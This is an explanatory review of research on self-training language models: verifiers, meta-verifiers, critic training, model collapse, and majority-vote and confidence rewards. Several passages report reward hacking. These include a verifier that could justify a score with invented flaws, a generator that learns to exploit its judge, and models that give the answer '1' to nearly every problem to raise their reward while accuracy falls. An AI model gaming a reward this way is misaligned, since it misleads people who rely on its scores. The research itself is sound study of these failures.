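DeepSeekMath-V2 faced this problem with proofs, which have no final number to compare. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A score of 1 meant complete and rigorous, 0.5 meant sound with small gaps, and 0 meant fatally flawed. The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's problems and then score it, with a reward of

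1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

provided it followed the required format.

Because this reward depends only on the score, the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score, justify it with an invented flaw, and still receive full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore asked the mathematicians to score the verifier's criticisms too, and used those scores to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the verifier's score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of the criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the verifier's scores less accurate. However, the meta-verifier also supplied those quality ratings, so some of the rise may reflect the verifier learning to write criticisms that the meta-verifier rates highly.

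The proof generator then trained against the verifier. It had to write a proof followed by an assessment of it, and its reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − verifier's score|) × quality of the assessment

where the meta-verification score gives the quality. A fatally flawed proof that the generator calls perfect earns nothing. If the generator correctly calls it flawed and explains why, it earns 0.24. A proof with small gaps earns 0.62 with an accurate assessment, but at most 0.50 if the generator calls it perfect. A rigorous proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The generator therefore does best by finding and fixing problems before it finishes, and admitting the ones it can't fix.

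Accuracy in this formula means agreement with the verifier. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof a 1, a generator that reports the flaw and scores its proof 0 earns 0.76, while one that claims the proof is perfect can earn the full 1. The incentive for honesty therefore depends on the verifier's accuracy, which is one reason the project kept retraining the verifier on new proofs.

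On the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and used the criticisms to write better proofs, for up to 16 rounds. It fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 on the 2024 Putnam. Human experts marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's judgement. When the model didn't fully solve a problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its proof.

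The outside information came from the mathematicians, who scored both proofs and criticisms. The system needed no reference solutions, and even the automatic labels in the last two rounds relied on what the models had learned from the mathematicians. The generator and verifier were also closely related. Each generator started from the verifier's weights, the next verifier started from a model that combined both skills, and a single model did both jobs in the final tests.

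### Learning to criticise from a reference solution

Wu and Raghunathan found a way to train a critic without experts. A model that can't find the mistake in a plausible solution can often find it when it also sees a correct one, because it only has to compare the two. So they used one model, Qwen3-8B, as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the problem, the attempt and the reference solution, and the student learns to write the criticism the teacher would write from the problem and the attempt alone.

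The student writes a criticism, and training moves its probabilities for each next token in that text towards the teacher's. Copying criticisms that the teacher had written didn't help, perhaps because the student then had no practice at continuing from its own sentences. A second reward, for verdicts that match the answer key, keeps the student's judgements accurate. After training, the verifier works without the reference solution.

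Wu and Raghunathan tested it on science problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in their initial trials. The model now solved 1.5% of them without a verifier and 21.0% with the trained verifier commenting on its attempts. The extra rounds of revision explain very little of this gain, since the same loop with an untrained verifier reached only 2.1%. A model about 30 times larger solved 8.0% without verification, although it had no chance to revise. The gains in mathematics were smaller. On problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than a fifth of the time, accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one.

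They also compared their method with a reward for good criticism, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, and saw little benefit from that reward. They had no access to DeepSeek's meta-verifier and used GPT-5.2 instead, so the result is weak evidence about a judge trained on expert scores.

The trained verifier could also help improve the generator's weights. Wu and Raghunathan started with a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning, and kept the verifier frozen. The generator wrote a solution and revised it using the verifier's comments, and its reward depended on whether the last revision matched the answer key. Its first attempts improved too, although the reward was only for the last revision. On the hard mathematics problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7% when tested without the verifier. Continuing ordinary reinforcement learning with the same amount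 of computation gave no improvement.

Another run suggests that most of this improvement came from practice at revising, not from the separately trained verifier. First-attempt accuracy across all the mathematics problems started at 23.7% and rose to 31.2% with the trained verifier. When the generator instead commented on its own work during training, without reference solutions, accuracy rose to 29.8%, about four-fifths of the same gain. The trained verifier made more difference after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% without.

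This system used outside answers in two ways. The verifier learned what to look for from reference solutions, and an answer key determined the generator's reward. The run with self-criticism used the answer key but not the reference solutions, so a bad comment could misdirect a revision but couldn't earn a reward for a wrong answer.

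## Does a model degrade when it is retrained on its own outputs?

The methods in the previous section all train a generator on its own text, and an answer key or an expert nearly always influences which text it learns from. A model that trains on its own outputs without such a check can lose quality and variety with each round, which is called model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) gave the first full account of it.

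"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" describes two stages of collapse. In early collapse, the model loses rare cases, which is easy to miss because average performance can hold steady or even improve. In late collapse, it confuses concepts and its outputs lose most of their variety. In one experiment, each language model was trained on text generated by its predecessor. After nine generations, the model answered a prompt about the architecture of church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

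Rare cases disappear first because of chance. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's answers uses an unusual method, and the next model trains on 1,000 answers drawn at random from the first. There is a 37% chance that none of them uses the method. A model that simply copies the frequencies in its training data will then never use it, and neither will any later generation. Shumailov and colleagues also identify two other sources of error. A model may be unable to represent its training data exactly, and the training procedure may not find the best version of the model.

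### The simplest case

Chance alone is enough to cause collapse, even in a model as simple as a bell curve with variance σ². Draw *n* points from the curve, fit a new curve to them, and throw the old one away. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the points from their own mean. Measured from the true mean, that average would be σ² in expectation. But the points lie closer to their own mean, and this lowers the result by the squared distance between the two means, which is σ²/*n* on average. Therefore

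expected new variance = σ² − σ²/*n* = (1 − 1/*n*) σ²

The same thing happens in every round, so after *t* rounds

expected variance = (1 − 1/*n*)*ᵗ* σ²

With 100 points per round, the curve loses an average of 1% of its variance each round, so about 37% remains on average after 100 rounds. A few unusually wide curves pull up that average, and in the median run only about 13% remains.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, as statisticians usually do, keeps the expected variance constant but doesn't prevent collapse either. The median run still ends with about 36% of the original variance, while a few very wide curves keep the average up.

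As the model's distribution narrows, its mean also drifts, because each round shifts it by a random amount and nothing corrects the error. After 100 rounds of the original procedure, the mean is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it started.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats recursive training as a random walk of this kind and derives how much synthetic data is needed to prevent collapse. For the bell curve, the sample has to grow faster than the number of rounds. If it grows with the square of the round number (100 points, then 400, then 900), the expected squared drift never exceeds 2% of the original variance, but round 100 alone requires a million points.

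### Replacing the old data or adding to it

The bell curve collapses partly because each round discards all earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued that this is unrealistic because developers keep their existing data when they train a new model. They instead studied what happens when generated data accumulates alongside the real data.

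The bell curve loses much less variance when each new batch is added to the old data instead of replacing it. In round *k*, the new batch is only 1/*k* of the pool, so the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/(*nk*²) instead of 1 − 1/*n*. With batches of 100, the losses are 1%, then 0.25%, then 0.11%, and they never add up to more than about 1.6%. The expected squared error of the mean never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the error from fitting the first batch of real data.

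According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), Gerstgrasser and colleagues also found that accumulating data prevented collapse in experiments with language models and diffusion models, which are often used to generate images. Later theoretical work extended the π²/6 limit to many other kinds of model.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that adding more generated data can keep random errors under control, but nothing in the process moves the model closer to the truth.

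Keeping all the data also means that each round takes more compute. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, think that developers take a third approach, adding new data to the old but training on a sample of limited size. Their evidence is the published training data of early Llama, GPT and Phi models, which reused old datasets and added newer text from the web. Developers have disclosed much less about their training data since 2023. If all the added data were synthetic, the share of real data in such a sample would fall every round.

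Researchers disagree about how much real data is enough. *A Theoretical Perspective* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a constant share of real data ensures convergence for one form of learning by transformers, the networks behind most language models. Yi and colleagues cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which even a small share of synthetic data could harm performance. Both can be true, because a model may converge and still be worse than one trained only on real data.

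Web text also comes from many models. Vu and colleagues found that training on other models' outputs can teach a model concepts missing from its own data, but it can also make the models perform more alike on shared tasks.

### What happens to large language models?

Early demonstrations of collapse often used small models, so it was unclear whether larger ones would collapse too. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested two OLMo-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion weights. In each of three rounds, each model generated a billion tokens of text and then trained on them. In some runs the model generated each text from scratch, and in others it continued from 3 or 64 tokens of real text.

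The average score on six tests fell in every run, from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0 for the smaller model and from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6 for the larger one. This decline is small compared with the jackrabbit example, but scores were still falling in the third round.

Using the model to filter its own text didn't help much. For one round, the smaller model wrote three times as much text, and the researchers kept a third of it, chosen by perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model. Keeping the middle third worked best, but the average score was 59.9, the same as before training.

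To check that the training settings weren't to blame, Nakamura and colleagues also trained the models on a billion tokens of real text. The smaller model improved to 60.6 with one collection and 66.3 with another. Real text didn't improve the larger model, which scored 65.3 and 65.1, but one round of training on its own text had lowered its score to 64.5. The evidence that synthetic text is harmful is therefore clearer for the smaller model.

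Nakamura and colleagues mostly blame the poor quality of the synthetic text, because the text was no less varied in the runs that did worse. When GPT-4o compared the smaller model's unprompted text with the original training text, it chose the original 86% of the time after one round and 98% after three.

They conclude that when self-training works, it is because people write the prompts, choose the tasks and design the filters, which brings in intelligence from outside the model. This is plausible, but they didn't test such a pipeline on the OLMo models. Huang and colleagues' sharpening experiments also show that a model's own probabilities can help choose among answers to the same question, though the OLMo models were writing free text, with no question to answer.

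Some of the damage comes from avoidable choices in training. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) starts from the mathematical fact that training a model on exact samples of its own output does not, on average, change its probabilities. If the model gives an answer 30% of the time, that answer makes up about 30% of its training data. Finite samples add random errors, but the training does not systematically make the model more confident.

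Ordinary training loops do push a model toward less varied answers. Sumit and colleagues had a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights answer 3,000 questions and train on its answers for five rounds. They trained it on each answer twice and sampled with top-p, a common method that excludes the least likely tokens. Over four rounds, the entropy of its answers, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible tokens, fell by 60%. Most of the drop came from training on each answer twice. Entropy stayed flat when the model trained on each answer once and sampled from all tokens, though they tried this combination only once.

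The model's accuracy on a separate set of multiple-choice questions fell only slightly, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But on the 20% of questions where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, which a developer who tracked only overall accuracy would have missed.

### Filtering with an imperfect verifier

Remedies for collapse include adding real data and filtering the generated data. In an experiment in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), a system had to recover the hidden mechanism behind some data. Its performance barely changed when it trained on its own outputs, but with independent verification it found the true mechanism.

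Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good a verifier has to be. Their theorem concerns a task with two possible labels. A generator labels examples and gets a share *p* of them wrong, a verifier accepts some of the labels, and a new model trains only on those. With TPR and FPR as before, the breakdown point is

*p*\* = 1 / (1 + FPR/TPR)

The new model becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below the breakdown point, *p*\*, and gets everything wrong if the rate is above it. The error rate is below *p*\* when more than half of the accepted labels are right. Without a verifier, *p*\* is 50%. The verifier in the first section, which accepted 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, raises it to 82%.

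This extreme result depends on strong assumptions. The new model is a simple linear classifier with unlimited data, and the verifier is equally accurate for both labels and judges each example independently. Yi and colleagues object that the theorem assumes the generator mislabels examples at random. If a real generator makes all its mistakes on one type of question, more data won't average them out.

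The change is more gradual with limited data. In one simulation with a weak verifier, a model trained on about 10,000 accepted examples did better than one trained on more.

Feng and colleagues then tried two more realistic tasks. In one, a transformer learned to predict the eigenvalues of small matrices, which are numbers that a program can calculate exactly. Its predictions were within 1% of the true values for 20.2% of matrices. When it generated 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it ranked most probable was that accurate for only 19.2%, so the model often failed to select an accurate answer it had generated.

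They next trained new transformers on the generator's predictions. Without a verifier, the new model was worse than the generator, even with 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the generator had learned from. A perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. They also tested verifiers that accepted every right answer and a random share of the wrong ones. With 10 million examples, the new model beat the generator as long as the verifier accepted no more than about half of the wrong answers.

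At this generator's error rate, the two-label formula would have allowed only about a quarter. Eigenvalues can be wrong in many ways, which probably makes the errors less harmful than labels that all point to the same wrong alternative. The verifiers' mistakes were also random, which made them less harmful than consistent ones.

The other task was to summarise news articles. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama-2 model on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with human summaries, then had it summarise every article in the collection. They kept some of its summaries and trained a new model on those. Choosing the summaries that shared the most words with the human versions worked best. A model trained on the best eighth beat one trained on all the human summaries when scored by the same kind of word overlap.

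When Llama-2 selected summaries by its own perplexity, the model trained on them still outperformed the generator. Llama-3 wrote better summaries, but selecting with it worked no better than selecting at random. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 tended to select examples that were easy to learn from, and that Llama-3's scores were less closely related to the quality of Llama-2's text. This is another reason not to choose a verifier by how well it generates. The result doesn't show that a model can improve without new information, because most of the articles were new to the generator.

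### What repeated filtering leads to

Feng and colleagues filtered the data once. Yi and colleagues asked what happens when the new model generates more data, the same verifier filters it, and the cycle repeats.

The theory uses linear regression, in which a model estimates a set of numbers from noisy data. The verifier has its own estimate of those numbers and accepts any data point close enough to what that estimate predicts. It only accepts or rejects each point, but these decisions still give the model some of the information in the verifier's estimate.

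Filtering removes data points that are far off, which reduces the random error left over from a small original dataset. It also pulls the model towards what the verifier accepts, which adds a systematic error if the verifier is wrong. A single round helps when it reduces random error more than it adds systematic error, and the verifier accepts enough examples.

Over many rounds, the random error fades and the verifier's opinion takes over. If θ*ₖ* is the model's estimate after *k* rounds and θ*c* is the verifier's opinion, then

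expected squared distance from θ*ₖ* to θ*c* ≤ ρ²*ᵏ* × (initial expected squared distance) + sampling noise

where ρ is between 0 and 1. The sampling noise disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing, and the model ends up at θ*c*. A stricter verifier gets it there faster but doesn't change the destination.

Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and each round of retraining halves the gap between the model's estimate and the verifier's. A model that starts at 8 moves to 9.5, 10.25, 10.63 and 10.81. Its error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds, then rises towards 1. A model that starts at 14 keeps improving, but its error never falls below 1. A model that starts at 10.5 gets worse from the first round. All three would converge to the true value only if the verifier were unbiased, and that would take repeated rounds.

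Yi and colleagues saw similar patterns in images of handwritten digits. They trained a small image generator on only 500 real digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images. A separate network, trained to distinguish real digits from generated ones, was used to select the most realistic tenth of the generated images of each digit. With this filtering, image quality improved quickly and then levelled off. On a standard measure where lower is better, the best model scored 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, the images degraded severely.

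The strongest verifier had learned from 60,000 real images, so the generator indirectly drew on far more data than its original 500 images. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the generator stopped improving sooner, and some of these verifiers eventually made it worse.

In a third test, a small language model wrote news summaries for 15 rounds, and the researchers kept those closest to the human versions. The model improved for several rounds and then stabilised. Without filtering, its scores fluctuated around the starting level.

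A verifier can be biased just because it has access to too little data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers verifiers that each have access to only a small and unrepresentative part of the data, as might happen when hospitals can't share records. Each verifier tends to reject good examples of cases that are missing from its own data.

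Accepting only good outputs can reduce variety too. According to *NOVA* (2026), retraining on early accepted outputs can lock a generator onto them and keep it from discovering other valid results. Song, Zhang and colleagues reported a drop in the chance that at least one of many answers is right, which is consistent with this.

### When stricter checking makes things worse

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, show that accepting only the most accurate answers can backfire even when the verifier is perfectly accurate. They also use linear regression, but their verifier has access to the exact error of each generated answer and accepts the answer if the error is below a threshold.

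A stricter threshold leaves fewer examples to learn from. The remaining questions can also be unhelpful, because the generator's answers are most likely to pass where it was already nearly right. When training updates only some of the model's weights, as in many forms of fine-tuning that use less compute, error can therefore fall and then rise as the threshold tightens. The fixed weights keep their original errors, which affect both the answers that pass and what the model can learn from them.

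Adding some randomness to the generator's answers can help. Suppose the model's best guess for a question is 8 and the right answer is 10. If it always answers 8, a strict verifier rejects every attempt and the model learns nothing. With more randomness, some attempts are close enough to 10 to pass, and training on those corrects the model. With too much randomness, few answers pass.

When training updates all the weights and enough answers pass, the squared error inherited from the original model shrinks roughly in proportion to

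(threshold / size of the added randomness)⁴

once the threshold is smaller than the randomness. Halving the threshold can therefore cut this part of the error to about a sixteenth. Repeated rounds reduce it further, without the plateau that Yi and colleagues found, because this verifier has no bias. Few real verifiers are that accurate, so Sheen and Zhou's results are best read as a limit on what filtering can do even with perfect judgement.

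### Can a model filter its own outputs?

These theories assume that the verifier knows something about the truth independently of the model in training. In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that errors grow exponentially over repeated rounds unless there is enough real data. But they also prove that a model can avoid collapse without such independent knowledge by filtering its outputs according to its own confidence, even if all the new data is synthetic.

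This proof uses "self" in a narrow sense. As Sumit and colleagues describe it, the model writes several candidate answers to each prompt, and the fixed base model scores them. The scorer is therefore a frozen copy that retains whatever it learned from real data before the loop began. The proof also concerns stability, and a model can avoid collapse without becoming more accurate.

Selecting answers by the model's confidence, without comparing several answers to the same question, may not work. Sumit and colleagues trained a model on the half of each round's answers in which it was most confident. After five rounds, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.6 percentage points more than at the start. This gap barely changed when they kept a random half instead. This was a single run, but training on the most confident answers would plausibly increase confidence. A model's answers can narrow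 in a similar way in reinforcement learning when the reward comes from its own votes.

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) compared filters inside and outside the model. Four code-writing models trained for five rounds on 5,000 of their own programs per round. Of the two outside filters, one kept programs that Python could compile and the other applied fixed rules on length and repetition. The two inside filters used the model's own scores.

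Every model got worse under every filter. On one set of programming problems, a small Qwen model's success rate fell from 37.2% to 4.3% after five rounds of retraining with no filter. It fell to 9.8% with a compiler filter and to 12.2% with a filter in which the model judged its own programs good or bad. This self-judging filter gave the best final result for three of the four models. On another set of problems, two of the models did best with no filter.

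Song, Cai and Zhao also prove that if a model gives the same score to everything it is likely to write, training it on outputs filtered by those scores is identical to unfiltered training. They saw signs of this in one model, whose approval scores rose while its programs got worse. They conclude that stable training needs outside verification, but their comparison only weakly supports this, because the outside filters didn't reliably do better.

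None of those filters tested whether the programs gave correct results, although with the Qwen model the compiler raised the share of runnable training programs from 33% to 90%. The models also took 3,000 training steps on only 5,000 programs per round, so they probably read the same programs many times. Sumit and colleagues had found that repetition was the main cause of growing overconfidence.

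## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

If a language model answers a mathematics problem many times, its most common answer is usually more accurate than a single attempt. Majority-vote reward turns this into a training signal that needs no answer key. The model answers each problem several times, and a program finds the most common final answer. Attempts that give this answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as if the most common answer were correct.

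Confidence rewards score each answer by how confident the model was while writing it, so they don't need a vote. One measure of confidence is the probability the model assigned to the text. Another is how little it spread its probability over alternatives.

### Gains without labels

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models with majority-vote reward on the test problems, without giving the models the answers. For each problem, a model wrote 64 answers for the vote and trained on 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on 500 MATH problems. A Llama model with 8 billion weights improved only from 4.6% to 10.0% on the AIME, and the Qwen model got slightly worse at graduate-level science questions.

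A model can become more accurate than its original votes, even though votes are all it has to learn from. The original model's votes were right on only 66.4% of the MATH problems (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*), and the trained model's single answers were right more often. This is partly because the system takes a new vote at every step, so the labels improve along with the model.

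Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained the same Qwen model on three sets of problems and tested it on other competitions. Its peak accuracy was about double that of the original model, whichever set it trained on. Early in training, it improved about as fast as a model trained on the true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the final performance with true answers, and then collapsed.

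### How the leading answer takes over

He and colleagues worked out what majority-vote reward does to a single problem. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives its leading answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. If training fully optimised the reward from one vote, the new probability would be

new *p* = *p* e^(1/β) / (*p* e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

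Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own leading answer multiplies the odds of that answer, *p*/(1 − *p*), by e^(1/β). The probabilities of the other answers all shrink by the same factor. This is a form of sharpening, and the formula does not depend on which answer is right.

Suppose β is 1, and the model gives a certain wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and various other answers the remaining 25%. The odds of the wrong answer start at 40 to 60, or 0.67. Each full update multiplies them by 2.72, which raises the wrong answer's share to 64% after the first update, 83% after the second, and 93% after the third. The right answer falls to 21%, then 10%, then 4%. Over the same three updates, the average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.93, which would look like successful training to anyone tracking only the reward.

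The derivation assumes that the same answer wins every vote, but with a small sample, the right answer might win the first vote by luck. A full update would then raise its probability to 59%, making it the new leader. Real training steps make only part of this update, so one lucky vote has less effect.

When a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more attempts makes a majority vote less likely to be right. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, a vote among three attempts is right 35% of the time. With 15 attempts this drops to 21%, and with 101 to about 2%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that extra attempts remove the random part of a vote's error but can't correct the vote when the model's most likely answer is wrong.

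He et al. also tested how often training changes a model's answer to a problem. They trained a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 MATH problems, using a confidence reward instead of votes. On 22 of them, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two of the others and from right to wrong on the last. On both problems that improved, the attempt with the highest reward was usually right, even though the model's default answer was wrong at first.

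### Why wrong votes do less harm than expected

Training with majority-vote reward does more than make each problem's leading answer more likely, because a model can also learn to solve problems on which its majority was wrong. Wilson and colleagues trained a Qwen model this way and tested it on 134 hard problems it had not trained on. At the start, its majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, its majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between votes would explain.

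The proposed explanation is that every problem changes the same weights. In a batch of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own votes account for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, and the other problems account for the rest. Wrong votes push the weights in many unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while the push towards correct reasoning is similar across problems and adds up. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the update from the whole batch still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them, according to a first-order estimate.

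How much wrong labels distort an update depends on whether the errors are unrelated. Wilson and colleagues reversed 20% of the true labels at random, which left the expected direction of the update unchanged. They then reversed the same share by a rule, targeting the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones. The cosine between the resulting update and the correct one fell to 0.29 (a cosine of 1 means they point the same way). When they reversed 31% by this rule, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

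True labels still gave better results than vote rewards over a whole run. After 20 steps, the accuracy of majority votes on the MATH problems had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote rewards and to 84.5% with true labels. The individual updates were nearly the same, so small differences must have built up. Wilson and colleagues found a hint of this over nine training steps, where the errors pointed slightly in the same direction from one step to the next.

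### Collapse

When Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed on DAPO, its reward jumped as its accuracy fell. It had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Always giving the same answer earns the maximum majority-vote reward, because every answer matches the majority.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracked a small Qwen model that ended up answering "1" to nearly every problem. Its average reward rose by almost half, while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer is 1.

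He and colleagues compared five rewards on DAPO, tuning the settings separately for each. All five helped at first and then failed, though in different ways:

| Reward | How it failed |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty (how far the model's probabilities are from uniform) | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole answer | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetitive text |
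| Low average entropy at each token | Repetitive text |

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, which are below one, so leaving out words raises it. Averaging over tokens removes that incentive but creates another, because repeated text is easy to predict and raises the average. He et al. combined the settings that had best delayed collapse with majority votes, but the model still collapsed after around 1,000 steps.

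Confidence rewards have much the same effect in programming. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried four of them on a small reasoning model. With the best reward, the model scored 16.6% on a set of programming problems after 30 steps, compared with 15.4% after 100 steps of training with real test cases. But between steps 10 and 100, the models' answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049. The model trained with self-certainty, one of the slowest rewards to fail in mathematics, declined most, to 9.3% by step 200.

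The starting model also affects how long training lasts. A Llama base model failed within 40 steps of majority-vote training, while a Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers showed no collapse during the run. Across seven models, the time to collapse was closely related to how much a model gained from reinforcement learning with true labels, so He and colleagues suggest using it to forecast that gain with little compute. They say the forecast needs no labels, but they define collapse by comparing the rewards with the true answers, so a developer without labels would need another way to detect it.

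### Why more problems can make it worse

When a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself, more training data makes it less robust, the opposite of its usual effect. He et al. trained the same model for 600 steps on problem sets of different sizes. It remained stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more.

One experiment used 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the initial majority votes were wrong. After 100 training steps, the votes on those problems were never right, yet the model's scores on two other competitions had improved. Small training sets confine the damage to the problems in them, but they don't prevent the model from learning wrong answers to those problems.

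Shafayat and colleagues think small sets are stable because the model soon settles on one answer to each problem. Once all its attempts agree, training has nothing more to reinforce. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the attempts still disagree, and the model can easily make them agree by giving a stock answer.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, turns this idea into a simple model. Each of *N* problems has two possible answers, and *z*ᵢ is the log-odds that the model gives one of them on problem *i*. Majority voting pushes *z*ᵢ towards whichever answer leads, with an average strength *F*(*z*ᵢ). All the problems also share one tendency, such as a liking for the answer "1", and λ measures how strongly it affects each of them. With a learning rate of η,

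d*z*ᵢ/d*t* = (η/*N*) *F*(*z*ᵢ) + ηλ² × (average of *F* over all problems)

The first term is the increase in how often the model gives the problem's own leading answer. It shrinks as *N* grows, because each problem comes up less often in training. The second term is the shared tendency, which doesn't shrink, because every problem contributes to it.

If half the problems lean one way and half the other, their contributions to the shared tendency cancel at first. Chance then creates a small imbalance, which grows while the problems are undecided. With three attempts per vote, a problem counts as undecided until its leading answer reaches about 79%. Problems in a large set stay undecided for longer, so the imbalance has more time to grow and can eventually give every problem the same answer. The number of problems needed for this collapse is roughly proportional to 1/λ², where λ is the strength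 of the shared tendency, so doubling λ cuts the number to about a quarter.

Ding tested the idea in a small transformer. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory predicted which runs would collapse less successfully, because it underestimated the danger. But it helps explain how the wrong votes in Wilson and colleagues' work can cancel in one batch while the same kind of training fails later. The votes cancel only until the model develops a habit that affects many problems at once.

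### Delaying the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to stop training when performance peaked, which they could detect by testing the model on a labelled 1% of the data. Another was to take all the votes from the original model before training. This kept training stable, because the model could no longer change its own labels, and worked about as well as using fresh votes. Finally, they trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, chosen by how strongly the model's attempts agreed. This prevented collapse for three passes through the data and gave results comparable to training on all of DAPO with true labels.

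There is some disagreement about fixed votes. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed votes were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but contributed far less to the update that true labels would give. They measured this in a different model, and mostly over short runs, where collapse was not yet a problem. Fixed votes may therefore make training more stable but slow early progress.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* stops the reward from acting directly on the tokens of the final answer, so training can't simply make an answer such as "1" more likely. Accuracy stayed close to the level reached by training with true labels. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an outside check that can overturn a popular wrong answer before training reinforces it.

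### Judging answers instead of counting them

A model can also judge its own answers by reading them, which may catch an error that most of its attempts share. He and colleagues tried this with the arithmetic game Countdown. The model proposed a calculation, then judged under a separate prompt whether it was correct. The model was rewarded according to that judgment.

This worked much better than a confidence reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the generator learned to exploit them, but their accuracy recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. For a model already trained to follow instructions, that share rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version of the same model improved with only one of the two judging prompts tested.

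The verdicts came from the model being trained, although He and colleagues present the result as evidence for external rewards. It helped that checking a Countdown solution takes only a little arithmetic, which the model could do. The result is therefore evidence for self-checking on tasks the model can easily check, and weaker evidence for rewards from outside the model.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) examined how close this kind of training can come to training with true labels. The system had only a model and a set of unlabelled logic puzzles, in which the solver must work out which islanders always lie and which always tell the truth. The model judged each of its answers several times, and the system discarded answers on which the verdicts were too divided. The system then trained the model to prefer the accepted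 answers to the rejected ones.

Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 solved 31.0% of the puzzles before training. One round of training on its own verdicts raised this to 40.7%, compared with 46.6% for one round with true labels. A second round on its own verdicts, using harder puzzles, raised it to 44.8%, compared with 53.3% when both rounds used true labels. The gap grew from about 6 points to 8.5. When a round with true labels followed a round of self-judgement, the model reached 53.2%, so it could still learn a good deal from true labels that it hadn't learned from its own verdicts.

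The 12-billion-weight version criticised and revised its answers, and training on the corrections raised its score from 47.5% to 52.8%, close to the 53.6% achieved with true labels. The 1-billion-weight version barely improved under any setting and often got worse. Puzzles also seem to be a favourable case. When Qi and colleagues used a broad collection of reasoning problems, many without a checkable answer, the 4-billion-weight model gained only 1.6 points on MATH problems.

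### Models that write their own problems

Some systems also generate the problems. Absolute Zero gets its correct answers by running code, but R-Zero has no such check. Its solver learns from majority votes over its own answers, and its problem-writer is rewarded most for problems on which the solver is about 50% confident.

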